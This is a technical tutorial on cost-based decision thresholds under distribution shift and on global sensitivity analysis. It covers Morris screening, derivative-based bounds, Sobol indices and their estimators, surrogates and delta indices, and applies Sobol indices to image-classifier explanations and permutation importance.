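Many systems turn a score into an action by comparing it with a decision threshold. Suppose a model gives each patient a probability p of being ill, a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the patient has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p), and not flagging has an expected cost of 4 × p. Flagging is cheaper when

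1 − p < 4p, that is, when p > 0.2.

The decision threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. This formula treats the model's predicted probability as the true risk, so it holds only for a calibrated model.

A threshold sweep tests how much depends on this choice:

1. Score a labelled test set and calculate the total cost at the chosen threshold and at several values around it.
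2. Count the decisions that differ from those at the chosen threshold.
3. Perturb the same cases, score them again and repeat the calculation.
4. Compare the decisions case by case before and after the perturbation, and count changes in each direction separately for ill and healthy patients.

Suppose 181 of the 1,000 patients in a test set are ill. The model is calibrated on clean scans, but blur hides signs of disease and lowers many scores.

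| Score | Patients, clean | Ill, clean | Patients, blurred | Ill, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 25 | 560 | 37 |
| 0.15 | 200 | 30 | 240 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 160 | 40 | 120 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 36 | 20 | 18 |

At a threshold of 0.2 on clean scans, the model flags 300 patients, of whom 174 are false alarms, and misses 55 others. Counting each miss as four false alarms gives a weighted loss of 174 + 4 × 55 = 394. The same calculation gives the other entries in the sweep.

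| Threshold | Decisions that differ from 0.2, clean | Cost, clean | Cost, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 444 | 444 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 394 | 504 |
| 0.3 | 160 | 434 | 564 |
| 0.6 | 260 | 584 | 654 |

At 0.2, blur reduces flags from 300 to 200 and increases misses from 55 to 97. More than 100 decisions may have changed, because any new flags would offset some of the lost ones in the total.

### Why a fixed threshold becomes wrong

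On blurred scans, 25% of the 240 patients with a score of 0.15 are ill. The model should flag them because their true risk is above 0.2, but it doesn't because their score is below the fixed threshold of 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduces the cost from 504 to 444, which recovers 60 of the 110 that blur adds at the original threshold. The other 50 remain because blurred scores separate ill from healthy patients less well, which no change of threshold can correct.

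The size of the correction depends on where the threshold lies. Overconfident scores are too close to 0 or 1. If the scores need a temperature of 2, a patient with a true risk of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, gets odds of 1 to 16, which is a score of 0.06. The best threshold therefore moves from 0.2 to 0.06. A threshold of 0.5 would not move, because even odds stay even. Two-class accuracy normally uses a threshold of 0.5, so it can stay the same while decisions at 0.2 get much worse.

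Label shift has a similar effect. If the share of patients who are ill rises from 5% to 20%, as in the earlier clinic example, the odds for every patient rise by a factor of 4.75. A patient with a score of 0.05 now has a true risk of 0.2, so the threshold on the old scores should fall to 0.05.

Kalita and Singh found a case of this in a set of retinal scans. Images showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training set but 25% of the test set, and the models recognised 14% of the drusen cases on average. Adjusting the models' scores for the test proportions raised this to 53% without retraining. The adjustment used the true proportions, which a clinic would have to estimate.

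Thresholds on confidence can fail in the same way. Lehmann and colleagues tested a rule that refers the least confident 10% of images to a person. The gain in accuracy on the remaining images shrank to about zero as corruption increased. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because when only 15% of predictions are right, even a perfect choice of which 10% to refer raises accuracy to just 16.7%. But the ranking by confidence also got worse. Its shortfall from an ideal ranking rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3. Moving the threshold would not fix the ranking, so the system needs another signal for referral, such as a separate detector for cloudy images.

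## Computing Sobol indices

A Sobol analysis varies all the factors together and divides the variance of the output among them. With many factors it takes thousands of model runs, so analysts usually begin with a screening test that needs fewer runs to find factors they can hold fixed. For 20 factors, ten paths of the Morris method (described below) take 210 runs, while a Sobol analysis with a sample size of 1,024 takes 22,528. If screening removes 14 of the factors, the Sobol analysis of the other six takes 8,192 runs.

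### Screening with the Morris method

The Morris method measures elementary effects. An elementary effect is the change in the output when one factor moves by a step Δ, divided by the step:

EE_i = [f(x with x_i raised by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ.

To build a path, the analyst starts at a random point and changes each factor once, in random order, keeping the earlier changes. With d factors, a path takes d + 1 model runs and gives one elementary effect per factor, so R paths take R(d + 1) runs. The table shows two paths for g(x) = x1 + 2·x2 + x1·x3 with steps of 1.

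| Path | Change | x1 | x2 | x3 | Score | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | |
| 1 | raise x3 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | x3: 1 |
| 1 | raise x1 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 3 | x1: 2.5 |
| 1 | raise x2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | x2: 2 |
| 2 | start | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | |
| 2 | raise x3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | x3: −1 |
| 2 | raise x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x1: 1 |
| 2 | raise x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | x2: 2 |

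The two effects of x3 average to zero, so an analyst who ranked factors by the plain mean would drop it. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) credits Francesca Campolongo and colleagues with the usual remedy, averaging the absolute values. That gives 1.75 for x1, 2 for x2 and 1 for x3. With many paths and small steps, the averages settle near 1.17, 2 and 0.80.

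The analyst also records the standard deviation of each factor's effects. For x2 it is zero, because a step in x2 always adds the same amount. For x1 and x3 it is 1, because the effect of each depends on the value of the other. A large standard deviation can also come from a nonlinear effect of a single factor, which the Morris method cannot distinguish from an interaction. In y = x², for example, the effect of x depends on where the step starts, even though x is the only factor.

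A large step can also miss fine structure. If the output is periodic in x_i with a period equal to the step, every elementary effect of x_i is zero.

### Upper bounds from derivatives

Replacing the large step with a derivative removes this blind spot. The derivative-based measure ν_i is the average of (∂f/∂x_i)² over the input distribution. It is useful for screening because it limits the total-order index S_Ti, the share of the output variance that involves factor i, alone or in combination with others. If V is the output variance, Kucherenko and Iooss give these limits for independent inputs:

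- S_Ti ≤ σ_i²·ν_i / V, if x_i is normal with standard deviation σ_i
- S_Ti ≤ (b − a)²·ν_i / (π²·V), if x_i is spread evenly between a and b.

A small ν_i forces the part of f that involves x_i to have a small variance. That part averages zero over x_i and has the same slope in x_i as f itself, and a function with an average of zero and gentle slopes cannot vary much. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends the argument to other distributions and allows the squared derivatives to count more in some parts of the range than in others.

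As calculated earlier, g has average squared derivatives of 2, 4 and 1 and a variance of 6. The bounds are therefore 2/6, 4/6 and 1/6. They equal the total-order indices because the inputs are normal and g is linear in each input when the others are fixed. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) gives another example with normal inputs where the bound is exact, and describes the method as a way to screen inputs with little computation.

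For other functions, the bound can be loose. Kucherenko and Iooss computed it for a standard test function that is the product of eight V-shaped functions, one for each input.

| Input | Total-order index | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.788 | 3.83 |
| x2 | 0.242 | 1.18 |
| x3 | 0.034 | 0.167 |
| x4 | 0.011 | 0.051 |
| x5 to x8, each | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

The bounds for x1 and x2 exceed 1, which no share can, so they contain no information. The bounds for the last four inputs are nearly five times too high but still small enough to justify dropping those inputs. Francom and Nachtsheim found the same pattern in their ten-parameter materials model. With 200 runs, the bound for the dominant input was 1.6, but the bounds for inputs 4 and 8 correctly showed that neither matters.

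The bounds are unreliable for ranking the remaining inputs. For example, in y = x1 + 0.1·sin(30·x2) with standard normal inputs, the x2 term is steep but small. It accounts for only 0.5% of the variance, yet the bound is 4.5 for x2 and 1.0 for x1. The bounds are also estimates, and in one of Kucherenko and Iooss's tests, some bounds estimated from fewer than 30 points were below the true index.

The amount of computation depends on how the analyst gets the derivatives. Moving one input at a time by a small amount takes d + 1 runs per point. If the software can differentiate backwards through the model, as it can for a neural network, getting all the derivatives at a point takes at most four to six times as much computation as one run, however many inputs there are. For a network with thousands of inputs, derivative-based screening therefore takes much less computation than the Morris method.

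### Splitting a function and its variance

Sobol indices come from Hoeffding's decomposition of f into a sum of terms:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + … + f_12…d(x1, …, x_d).

Each term is built from averages. E[f | x_i] means the average output when x_i is fixed and everything else varies.

1. The constant f₀ is the overall average, E[f].
2. The term for one factor is f_i = E[f | x_i] − f₀.
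3. The term for a pair is f_ij = E[f | x_i, x_j] − f_i − f_j − f₀, which is what remains of their joint effect after removing the separate ones.
4. Terms for three or more factors follow the same pattern.

If the factors are independent, each term averages to zero over any one of its own factors. The terms are therefore orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages to zero. For example, in the product of f_1 and f_13, only f_13 depends on x3, so averaging over x3 first gives f_1 times zero.

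The variance V is the average of (f − f₀)². Squaring the sum of terms produces the square of each term and many cross products, and the cross products average to zero. What remains is

V = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + … + V_12…d,

where V_i is the variance of f_i, V_ij is the variance of f_ij, and so on. Dividing by V turns these into shares that add up to 1. When factors are correlated, the cross products no longer vanish, and analysts need other measures, such as Shapley effects.

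With ten factors there are 1,023 terms, and with 20 there are more than a million. Few analysts estimate them all. Most report two numbers for each factor:

- the first-order index, S_i = V_i / V, which is the share from factor i alone
- the total-order index, S_Ti, which is the sum of all the shares that involve factor i.

S_i is the share of the variance V that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the value of x_i. S_Ti is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned the values of all the other factors. That is, S_Ti = E[Var(f | all factors except x_i)] / V.

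### The indices of g, by hand

The average of g is f₀ = 0. Fixing x1 and averaging over the other inputs gives f₁ = E[g | x1] = x1, because x2 and x3 both average to zero. In the same way, f₂ = 2·x2 and f₃ = 0. The pair term for x1 and x3 is x1 + x1·x3 − x1 = x1·x3, and the other interaction terms are zero. The three nonzero terms have variances of 1, 4 and 1, for a total of 6.

| Factor | Variance alone | Variance in interactions | First-order index | Total-order index |
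|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| x2 | 4 | 0 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| x3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Sum | | | 5/6 | 7/6 |

The first-order indices add up to 5/6 because they exclude the interaction between x1 and x3. The total-order indices add up to 7/6 because they include that interaction twice, once for x1 and once for x3. If a model has no interactions, both sums are 1.

The zero for x3 is consistent with the earlier result that fixing x3 at zero removes a sixth of the variance, because the zero describes an average over all values of x3. When x3 is fixed at a value c, the variance of g is (1 + c)² + 4, which is 5 at c = 0, 4 at c = −1 and 8 at c = 1. Averaged over the distribution of x3, it is exactly 6, the full variance of g, so learning x3 does not reduce the variance on average. The 1/6 is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when x1 and x2 are known. The only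 uncertainty left then comes from x1·x3, with a variance of x1², which averages 1.

An analyst should therefore use the total-order index to decide which factors to fix and the first-order index to decide which input to measure more accurately.

The difference between an input's first-order and total-order indices can be much larger than it is in g. In their paper on the *sensobol* software package, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) analysed a model of population growth with three inputs: the growth rate, the starting population and the maximum population that the environment can support. The growth rate had a first-order index of 0.03, the lowest of the three, and a total-order index of 0.76. Its interaction with the starting population accounted for 67% of the variance.

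### The sampling scheme

The definitions contain an average inside a variance, so computing the indices directly would take two nested loops of model runs. The standard scheme avoids this by reusing columns of random numbers.

1. Draw a table with N rows and 2d columns, and convert each column to the distribution of its factor. The first d columns form matrix A and the last d form matrix B.
2. For each factor i, copy A and replace its column i with column i of B. Call the result C_i.
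3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the d mixed matrices. This takes N(d + 2) runs.
4. Estimate V from the outputs of A and B.
5. Compute the two indices for each factor with Jansen's estimators:

S_i = 1 − (1/2N)·Σ [f(B) − f(C_i)]² / V

S_Ti = (1/2N)·Σ [f(A) − f(C_i)]² / V,

where each sum compares the outputs in matching rows.

The second formula works because a row of A and the matching row of C_i differ only in x_i. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws is their variance, so half the average squared difference between the outputs for these rows measures the variance that remains when every other factor is known. In the first formula, the matching rows of B and C_i share only x_i. Half the average squared difference between their outputs is the variance that remains when x_i is known, and subtracting its share of the total variance from 1 leaves the share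 that x_i explains.

Here is one row of the scheme for g:

| Matrix | x1 | x2 | x3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C_1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| C_2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| C_3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the true variance of 6, this row gives x3 a total-order index of ½·(1.5 − 2)²/6 = 0.02 and a first-order index of 1 − ½·(0 − 2)²/6 = 0.67. It gives x2 a first-order index of 1 − ½·(0 − 3.5)²/6 = −0.02. All three are far from the true values, and the pair for x3 is impossible, because a factor's total-order index includes its first-order effect and so cannot be smaller. The estimates are meaningful only when averaged over many rows.

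There are many alternatives to Jansen's formulas. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tested eight ways of computing the total-order index on thousands of randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. They measured the correlation between each formula's ranking of the inputs and the true ranking. Jansen's estimator and three others had a median correlation of about 0.9. Three older or less common formulas had a median of about 0.35, the worst had about 0.2, and some of their rankings were close to the reverse of the true order. The "true" indices were large-sample estimates from Jansen's formula, which could favour it slightly, but two unrelated formulas did equally well.

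Jansen's formulas are still used. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) uses them for both indices because they are numerically stable and have low variance in strongly nonlinear models.

### Spreading the points evenly

Independent random points leave clusters and gaps. Low-discrepancy sequences, also called quasi-random numbers, fill the space more evenly, and for smooth functions this makes the error fall faster as N grows. Sobol also devised the best-known of these, the Sobol sequence, which is a set of points rather than a share of variance like a Sobol index. *sensobol* uses such a sequence by default and describes quasi-random numbers as the safest choice when the function's behaviour is unknown. Random points may do better when interactions among many factors dominate.

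The sequence should fill all 2d columns at once, with A and B as its left and right halves. In the version that *sensobol* prints, every entry of the first row is 0.5, so A, B and the mixed matrices all start with the same point, which adds nothing to any of the sums. Other versions start with a row of zeros, which becomes minus infinity when converted to a normal distribution. Random scrambling prevents both problems.

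### How errors appear

The table gives the approximate standard error of each index of g, calculated for independent random points and Jansen's estimators. N = 64 takes 320 runs, and N = 1,024 takes 5,120.

| Index | True value | Standard error, N = 64 | Standard error, N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_1 | 0.167 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| S_2 | 0.667 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| S_3 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| S_T1 | 0.333 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
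| S_T2 | 0.667 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| S_T3 | 0.167 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

About half of all estimates of S_3 will be negative, whatever the sample size, because the true value is zero and negative errors are about as likely as positive ones. The estimate of S_T2 will fall below the estimate of S_2 about half the time, because their true values are equal. In the first-order ranking, x3 will rank above x1 in roughly one repeat out of seven with N = 64, but almost never with N = 1,024.

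A slightly negative index is therefore normal, and the analyst should report it unchanged. Replacing negative values with zero hides the size of the error and biases the average upwards. But an index of −0.3 with a narrow interval usually means that the rows of two matrices are misaligned or that the code uses the wrong matrix. Running the code first on g, whose indices are known, catches such mistakes.

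Azzini, Mara and Rosati (2020), in *Monte Carlo estimators of first- and total-orders Sobol' indices*, explain that a large mean output can also cause errors in one popular first-order formula, which multiplies the output itself by a difference between two outputs. Adding 100 to every output of a test function left its variance at about 14 but made that formula's estimates much worse for the interacting inputs. A model that predicts house prices around 300,000 euros could have the same problem. Subtracting the mean output first largely avoids it, and Jansen's formulas are unaffected because they use only differences between outputs, so any added constant cancels.

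Azzini and colleagues also propose a pair of estimators that never give a total-order index below the first-order one. For a factor with no interactions, the two estimates are identical even at N = 10. The method needs 2N(d + 1) runs instead of N(d + 2), nearly twice as many for 20 factors. With the same number of runs, their first-order estimator outperformed the popular formula, but they did not compare it with Jansen's. Their first-order estimates can still be negative.

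Bootstrap intervals show the likely size of the error in the indices without new model runs. The analyst draws N row numbers at random with replacement, takes those rows from every matrix, recomputes the indices, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues did this for the eight-input test function from the section on derivatives, using N = 1,024 rows and 10,240 model runs.

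| Index | True value | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_1 | 0.716 | 0.724 | 0.584 to 0.854 |
| S_T1 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.728 to 0.868 |
| S_2 | 0.179 | 0.184 | 0.110 to 0.261 |
| S_T2 | 0.242 | 0.243 | 0.217 to 0.269 |
| S_3 | 0.024 | 0.025 | −0.005 to 0.054 |
| S_T3 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.030 to 0.039 |

The estimates are much closer to the true values than the intervals suggest, probably in part because the bootstrap treats the rows as independent draws and ignores the even spacing of quasi-random points. The intervals for S_1 and S_T1 overlap, and Puy and colleagues warn that this can hide an interaction. Bootstrapping the difference S_T1 − S_1 directly is better, since both estimates come from the same runs and share some of their error.

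*sensobol* also estimates the indices of a dummy, an imaginary factor with no effect, and treats any index below the dummy's as indistinguishable from numerical error. By this test x3 has no detectable effect, although its total-order estimate of 0.035 is almost exactly right. The test is too strict for Jansen's total-order formula, which gives exactly zero for a factor with no effect because f(A) and f(C_i) are then equal in every row. The dummy's larger value must come from a different, noisier formula.

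A simpler check is to compute the indices from the first 256 rows, then 512, then 1,024, and see whether the ranking stops changing. Ranking takes fewer runs than precise estimation. In the comparison of eight estimators, Jansen's estimator ranked inputs well with 2 to 20 runs per input and almost perfectly from about 40 to 60. For 20 inputs, near-perfect ranking would therefore take roughly 800 to 1,200 runs, against 22,528 for the full analysis with N = 1,024. The test functions in that comparison had a few strong inputs and many weak ones by design, so a model whose inputs are all about equally important would need more runs.

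An analyst can also estimate first-order indices from existing runs by sorting them by x_i, dividing them into bins, and taking the variance of the bins' average outputs as an estimate of V_i. With 1,024 runs and 30 bins, even a factor with no effect gets an index of about 0.03 by chance. This method cannot provide total-order indices, because existing runs rarely include pairs that differ in only one factor.

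### Surrogates

When each run is a training job or a long physical simulation, the analyst can fit a surrogate, a faster model that imitates the original, and apply the sampling scheme to that. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, point out that in explainable machine learning, "surrogate" also means a simplified model that people can read. A surrogate used to compute Sobol indices needs to be accurate, but it can be as opaque as the original.

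Polynomial chaos, one common type of surrogate, writes the output as a weighted sum of polynomials that are orthogonal under the input distribution and, apart from the constant, have variance 1. The variance of the surrogate is then the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the constant. Each Sobol index is the sum of the squared weights for the terms it covers, divided by this variance. With normal inputs, g is already in this form. Its weights are 1 for x1, 2 for x2 and 1 for x1·x3, and their squares are the 1, 4 and 1 of the hand calculation. The difficulty is the number of weights, which reaches 1,771 for all polynomials up to degree 3 in 20 inputs.

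*Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) obtains derivative-based measures from the same kind of surrogate. Francom and Nachtsheim see little need for this, because a surrogate accurate enough to give good derivatives can give the total-order indices directly. They also warn that surrogates built from decision trees have jumps and so give poor derivatives.

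A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random. After fitting, it gives a predicted output and a variance at each new point. The variance is small near points the analyst has already run and grows farther away. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend Gaussian processes for budgets of about 10 to 100 runs per input, and tree-based or spline-based surrogates for 100 to 1,000.

On a ten-parameter model, a spline surrogate fitted to 1,000 runs gave the same indices as two million direct runs. The direct method, which identifies each input's share by varying it at its own frequency, was unreliable with 1,000 runs and became more accurate than the surrogate only after tens of thousands. This result comes from one model, and Azzini and colleagues recommend surrogates only for smooth relationships with few enough inputs. A model with sudden jumps, such as one that returns only "approve" or "reject",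 is harder to approximate.

Errors in the surrogate cause errors in the indices. Suppose a surrogate for g learns x1 + 2·x2 but misses the product term. It explains 5/6, or 83%, of the variance, which many analysts would accept. Its first-order and total-order indices are both 0.2 for x1, 0.8 for x2 and 0 for x3. The correct total-order indices are 0.33 for x1 and 0.17 for x3. Because surrogate runs take very little compute, the analyst can use millions of them and get very narrow bootstrap intervals around the wrong values.

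To detect this, the analyst should compare the surrogate with the real model on fresh runs. Here the comparison would show that the surrogate leaves 17% of the variance unexplained. Any factor might contribute to that 17%, so a total-order index of zero is not enough reason to drop x3.

A Gaussian process can include some of this uncertainty in the intervals. The analyst draws many functions consistent with the runs, computes the indices for each, and reports their spread. *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge* (Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan, 2026; first published in 2021) compared Gaussian processes with neural networks as surrogates for 3D printing and lake temperatures. The neural networks gave narrower bounds on the indices. Narrower bounds are better only if they still contain the true values, and a surrogate can produce narrow bounds that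 miss them.

### When variance is a poor summary

Critics object that Sobol indices reduce all uncertainty to variance, which can poorly describe a distribution with a long tail or two peaks. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues list this among the method's known limitations.

Suppose a model predicts how many minutes late a delivery will be. Traffic and weather each add a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. On 1% of days a lorry breaks down, which adds 100 minutes. The breakdown contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99 to the variance, while traffic and weather contribute 25 each. The breakdown therefore has a Sobol index of 0.66 and the other two have 0.17 each, although traffic and weather cause all the variation among the 99% of days without a breakdown.

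Moment-independent measures, such as the delta index mentioned earlier, compare whole distributions instead. For factor i, the delta index is

δ_i = ½·E[ ∫ |p(y) − p(y | x_i)| dy ],

where p(y) is the distribution of the output and p(y | x_i) is its distribution when x_i is fixed. The integral is the area between the two curves, and the average is over the values of x_i. The index is 0 if the output is independent of x_i, and it never exceeds 1.

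For the deliveries, δ is 0.02 for breakdowns and 0.31 for each of the other two inputs, which reverses the variance-based ranking. Breakdowns have a low δ because, on most days, learning that none has occurred hardly changes the forecast. Both rankings are correct. A company that pays heavy penalties for long delays should use the variance-based ranking, because the rare days cost it most. The delta index is more useful to a customer who wants to know what affects an ordinary delivery.

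The delta index also detects effects that a first-order index misses. Fixing x3 in g changes the spread of the output but not its average, so δ_3 is positive even though S_3 is zero. In Francom and Nachtsheim's model, fixing input 3 at three quarters of its range gives the output distribution two peaks, which cannot be seen from a variance alone.

However, delta indices don't add up to a fixed total or separate a factor's own effect from its interactions. They also need more runs, because a whole distribution is harder to estimate than a variance. Francom and Nachtsheim used ten million runs for their reference values and found that a surrogate was about ten times as accurate as a method that works directly from existing runs.

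Checking whether the choice of measure matters takes no extra model runs. The outputs for matrix A are already a random sample, so a histogram of them will show whether the distribution has a long tail or a second peak. If the histogram has a single peak and is roughly symmetric, Sobol indices are the better choice because they are easier to interpret. Otherwise, the analyst should report both measures or apply the Sobol analysis to the quantity that matters, such as whether a delivery is more than an hour late.

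## Applying Sobol indices to neural networks and correlated features

A Sobol analysis of separate pixels takes too many model runs to be practical for an image network. A 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so even with a sample size of N = 32, the standard scheme takes 32 × 50,178 runs, or about 1.6 million, to explain one prediction. To reduce this number, the analyst groups the pixels into regions and varies all the pixels in a region together, so that each region counts as one factor.

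### Image regions

The approach comes from Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. Their procedure for one photograph has four steps:

1. Lay an 11-by-11 grid over the picture, which gives 121 regions.
2. Draw a number between 0 and 1 for each region from a Sobol sequence. A 1 leaves the region as it is, a 0 replaces it with a plain baseline colour, and values in between fade it.
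3. Run the network on each faded picture and record its score for the class in question.
4. Compute each region's total-order index with Jansen's estimator and display the indices as a heat map.

With N = 32, this takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs. With so few rows, the standard error of an index is about a quarter of its value even if the differences in score are roughly normal. The estimates can therefore separate strong regions from weak ones but can't rank similar ones.

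Fel and colleagues compared their maps with those from RISE, a 2018 method that hides random parts of the picture and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the network's score high. They used the deletion score, which is the area under the curve of class probability as a program greys out pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest. A low score means that the map found pixels the network relied on. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, the Sobol maps scored 0.121, and RISE scored 0.127 with about twice as many runs of the network. Deleting pixels in random order scored 0.235.

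The Sobol maps also converged faster. On a 7-by-7 grid, the Sobol ranking of regions after 1,000 runs had a correlation of 0.8 with the Sobol ranking after 10,000 runs, while the same comparison for RISE gave 0.65. After 7,000 runs, the correlations were 0.97 for Sobol and 0.73 for RISE. This is evidence only of stability, because a method can converge quickly on a wrong map. Cutting the Sobol budget to 492 runs raised the deletion score to 0.151, clearly worse than RISE with its full budget.

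On text, the method did worse than simple word removal. For a BERT model that classifies film reviews, removing one word at a time and recording the change in the model's score gave a word-deletion score of 0.531, against 0.662 for the Sobol indices (lower is again better). The random masks removed half the words on average, which often destroyed the evidence for the classification, so the method could not locate it. When Fel and colleagues removed far fewer words, the Sobol score improved to 0.527, so the worse result was mostly due to the chosen range of perturbation.

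### Later comparisons

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) replaced the Sobol index with HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence between a region's mask and the score. HSIC can use the same random masks for every region, so the number of model runs doesn't grow with the number of regions, as N(d + 2) does. The table shows deletion scores from both papers. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, needs access to the network's internals, while the other methods need only its outputs.

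| Network | Sobol, both papers | RISE, 2021 | RISE, 2022 | HSIC, 2022 | Integrated Gradients, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.121 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.123 |
| VGG16 | 0.109 | 0.121 | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| EfficientNet | 0.104 | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.115 | 0.093 | 0.093 |

The Sobol maps beat RISE on all four networks in the 2021 paper but on only two in the 2022 paper. The Sobol figures in the two papers are identical to three decimals, although the second used 1,000 photographs instead of 2,000, so the 2022 figures may be copies of the earlier ones. If so, the 2022 paper did not score Sobol and RISE on the same set of photographs, and gaps of less than 0.01 between them mean little.

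The insertion score measures how quickly the class probability rises as pixels are added to a blank picture in order of importance, with a faster rise giving a higher score. RISE scored 0.554 on ResNet-50, HSIC 0.481 and Sobol 0.370, and the order was the same on the other three networks. Fel and colleagues had preferred deletion because insertion depends heavily on the first few pixels added, when the picture is still very unlike the original. *Making Sense of Dependence* suggests that insertion favours spread-out maps and deletion favours sharp ones. Even so, HSIC beat Sobol on both scores with every network, and took 1.7 seconds per picture compared with 5.3 for Sobol.

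The choice of baseline colour also affects the results. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), which used a different deletion protocol, found that RISE did better with a black baseline than with a uniform one, while Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline performed best among the model-agnostic methods tested.

More recent work searches for the important regions directly. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, describe RISE and HSIC as only moderately faithful to the network. A greedy search repeatedly adds whichever region raises the score most, which takes about 2,080 runs for 64 regions. This search maximises nearly the same quantity that the insertion score measures, which partly explains its lead on that score. Still, someone who only wants a heat map now has little reason to choose Sobol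 indices. Their remaining advantage is that they have a definite meaning as shares of variance. Comparing first-order and total-order maps also shows where regions matter jointly. In one photograph of a lynx, the tips of the ears mattered only when an eye was visible.

Those shares apply only to one photograph and one way of fading it. The masks are independent by design, so the variance decomposition is valid, but the patchy, half-faded images they produce are unlike anything in the training data.

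### Brightness, rotation and tilt

Manufacturers, by contrast, usually want to know whether lighting or camera position affects the classifier more. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) treated these conditions as the factors in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*. To test a ResNet-18 trained to recognise six weld types, they generated 1,000 versions of one weld picture, varying brightness from 0 to 2 times the original, rotation from −30 to 30 degrees and tilt from −20 to 20 degrees. They then fitted a polynomial surrogate to the log-odds of the predicted class and calculated the Sobol indices from the surrogate's squared coefficients.

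| Factor | Alone | In interactions | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.689 |
| Brightness | 0.171 | 0.253 | 0.424 |
| Rotation | 0.110 | 0.187 | 0.297 |

The last two columns are sums of the published terms. The paper's text gives brightness and rotation 0.03 each, but its table lists 0.03 as the interaction between them. Interactions account for 35% of the variance for this picture, which testing each condition separately would miss.

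For a second test, Bahr and colleagues photographed a car emblem 100 times with a real camera and lamp, and ran the pictures through a classifier from BMW's factories. Brightness alone accounted for 0.229 of the variance, rotation alone for 0.368 and their interaction for 0.403. These figures are less certain than those for the weld, because the surrogate had a relative error of 0.23, compared with 0.057 for the weld.

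Part of each interaction comes from the ranges. At zero brightness the picture is black, so rotating it cannot change the score, which alone creates an interaction. A range taken from the factory's own lighting records might give a much smaller interaction. Bahr and colleagues also leave open whether indices from one picture hold for others. One could settle this by repeating the analysis on a few hundred pictures and reporting the spread.

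### The link to permutation importance

Tabular models need no masks, and teams that use permutation importance already compute something close to a total-order index. If the features are independent, shuffling column i gives

mean squared change in prediction = 2 × V × S_Ti,

where V is the variance of the predictions. The reason is the one behind Jansen's total-order formula. Shuffling column i replaces x_i with an independent draw from the same distribution and leaves the other features alone, so a row and its shuffled version correspond to matching rows of the matrices A and C_i in the sampling scheme. Half the mean squared difference between their outputs is therefore V·S_Ti.

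For g(x) = x1 + 2·x2 + x1·x3, with V = 6, the mean squared changes are 4, 8 and 2. Dividing them by 2V = 12 gives the total-order indices calculated earlier, 2/6, 4/6 and 1/6.

Ordinary permutation importance records the rise in error, which can differ from the mean squared change in prediction. If e is the true answer minus the original prediction, the mean squared error rises by the mean squared change plus twice the average of e × (old prediction − new prediction). The second term is zero if e is pure noise, unrelated to the features. In the earlier example where the true target was x1 + 2·x2, this term was −2 for x3 and exactly cancelled the mean squared change, so x3 scored zero. An analyst who wants the Sobol index should therefore record the mean squared change in prediction, which also needs no labels.

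In *Technical note*, a hydrology preprint, Yeste, Melsen and colleagues (2026) credited the relation to a 2015 paper by Wei and colleagues and tested it on three river models with 5, 9 and 13 parameters. The output was a score for how well each model reproduced the daily flow of three German rivers. They first computed total-order indices directly with n = 10,000, which took 150,000 runs per river for the largest model. They then trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear model on 10,000 of those runs and applied permutation importance to these surrogates.

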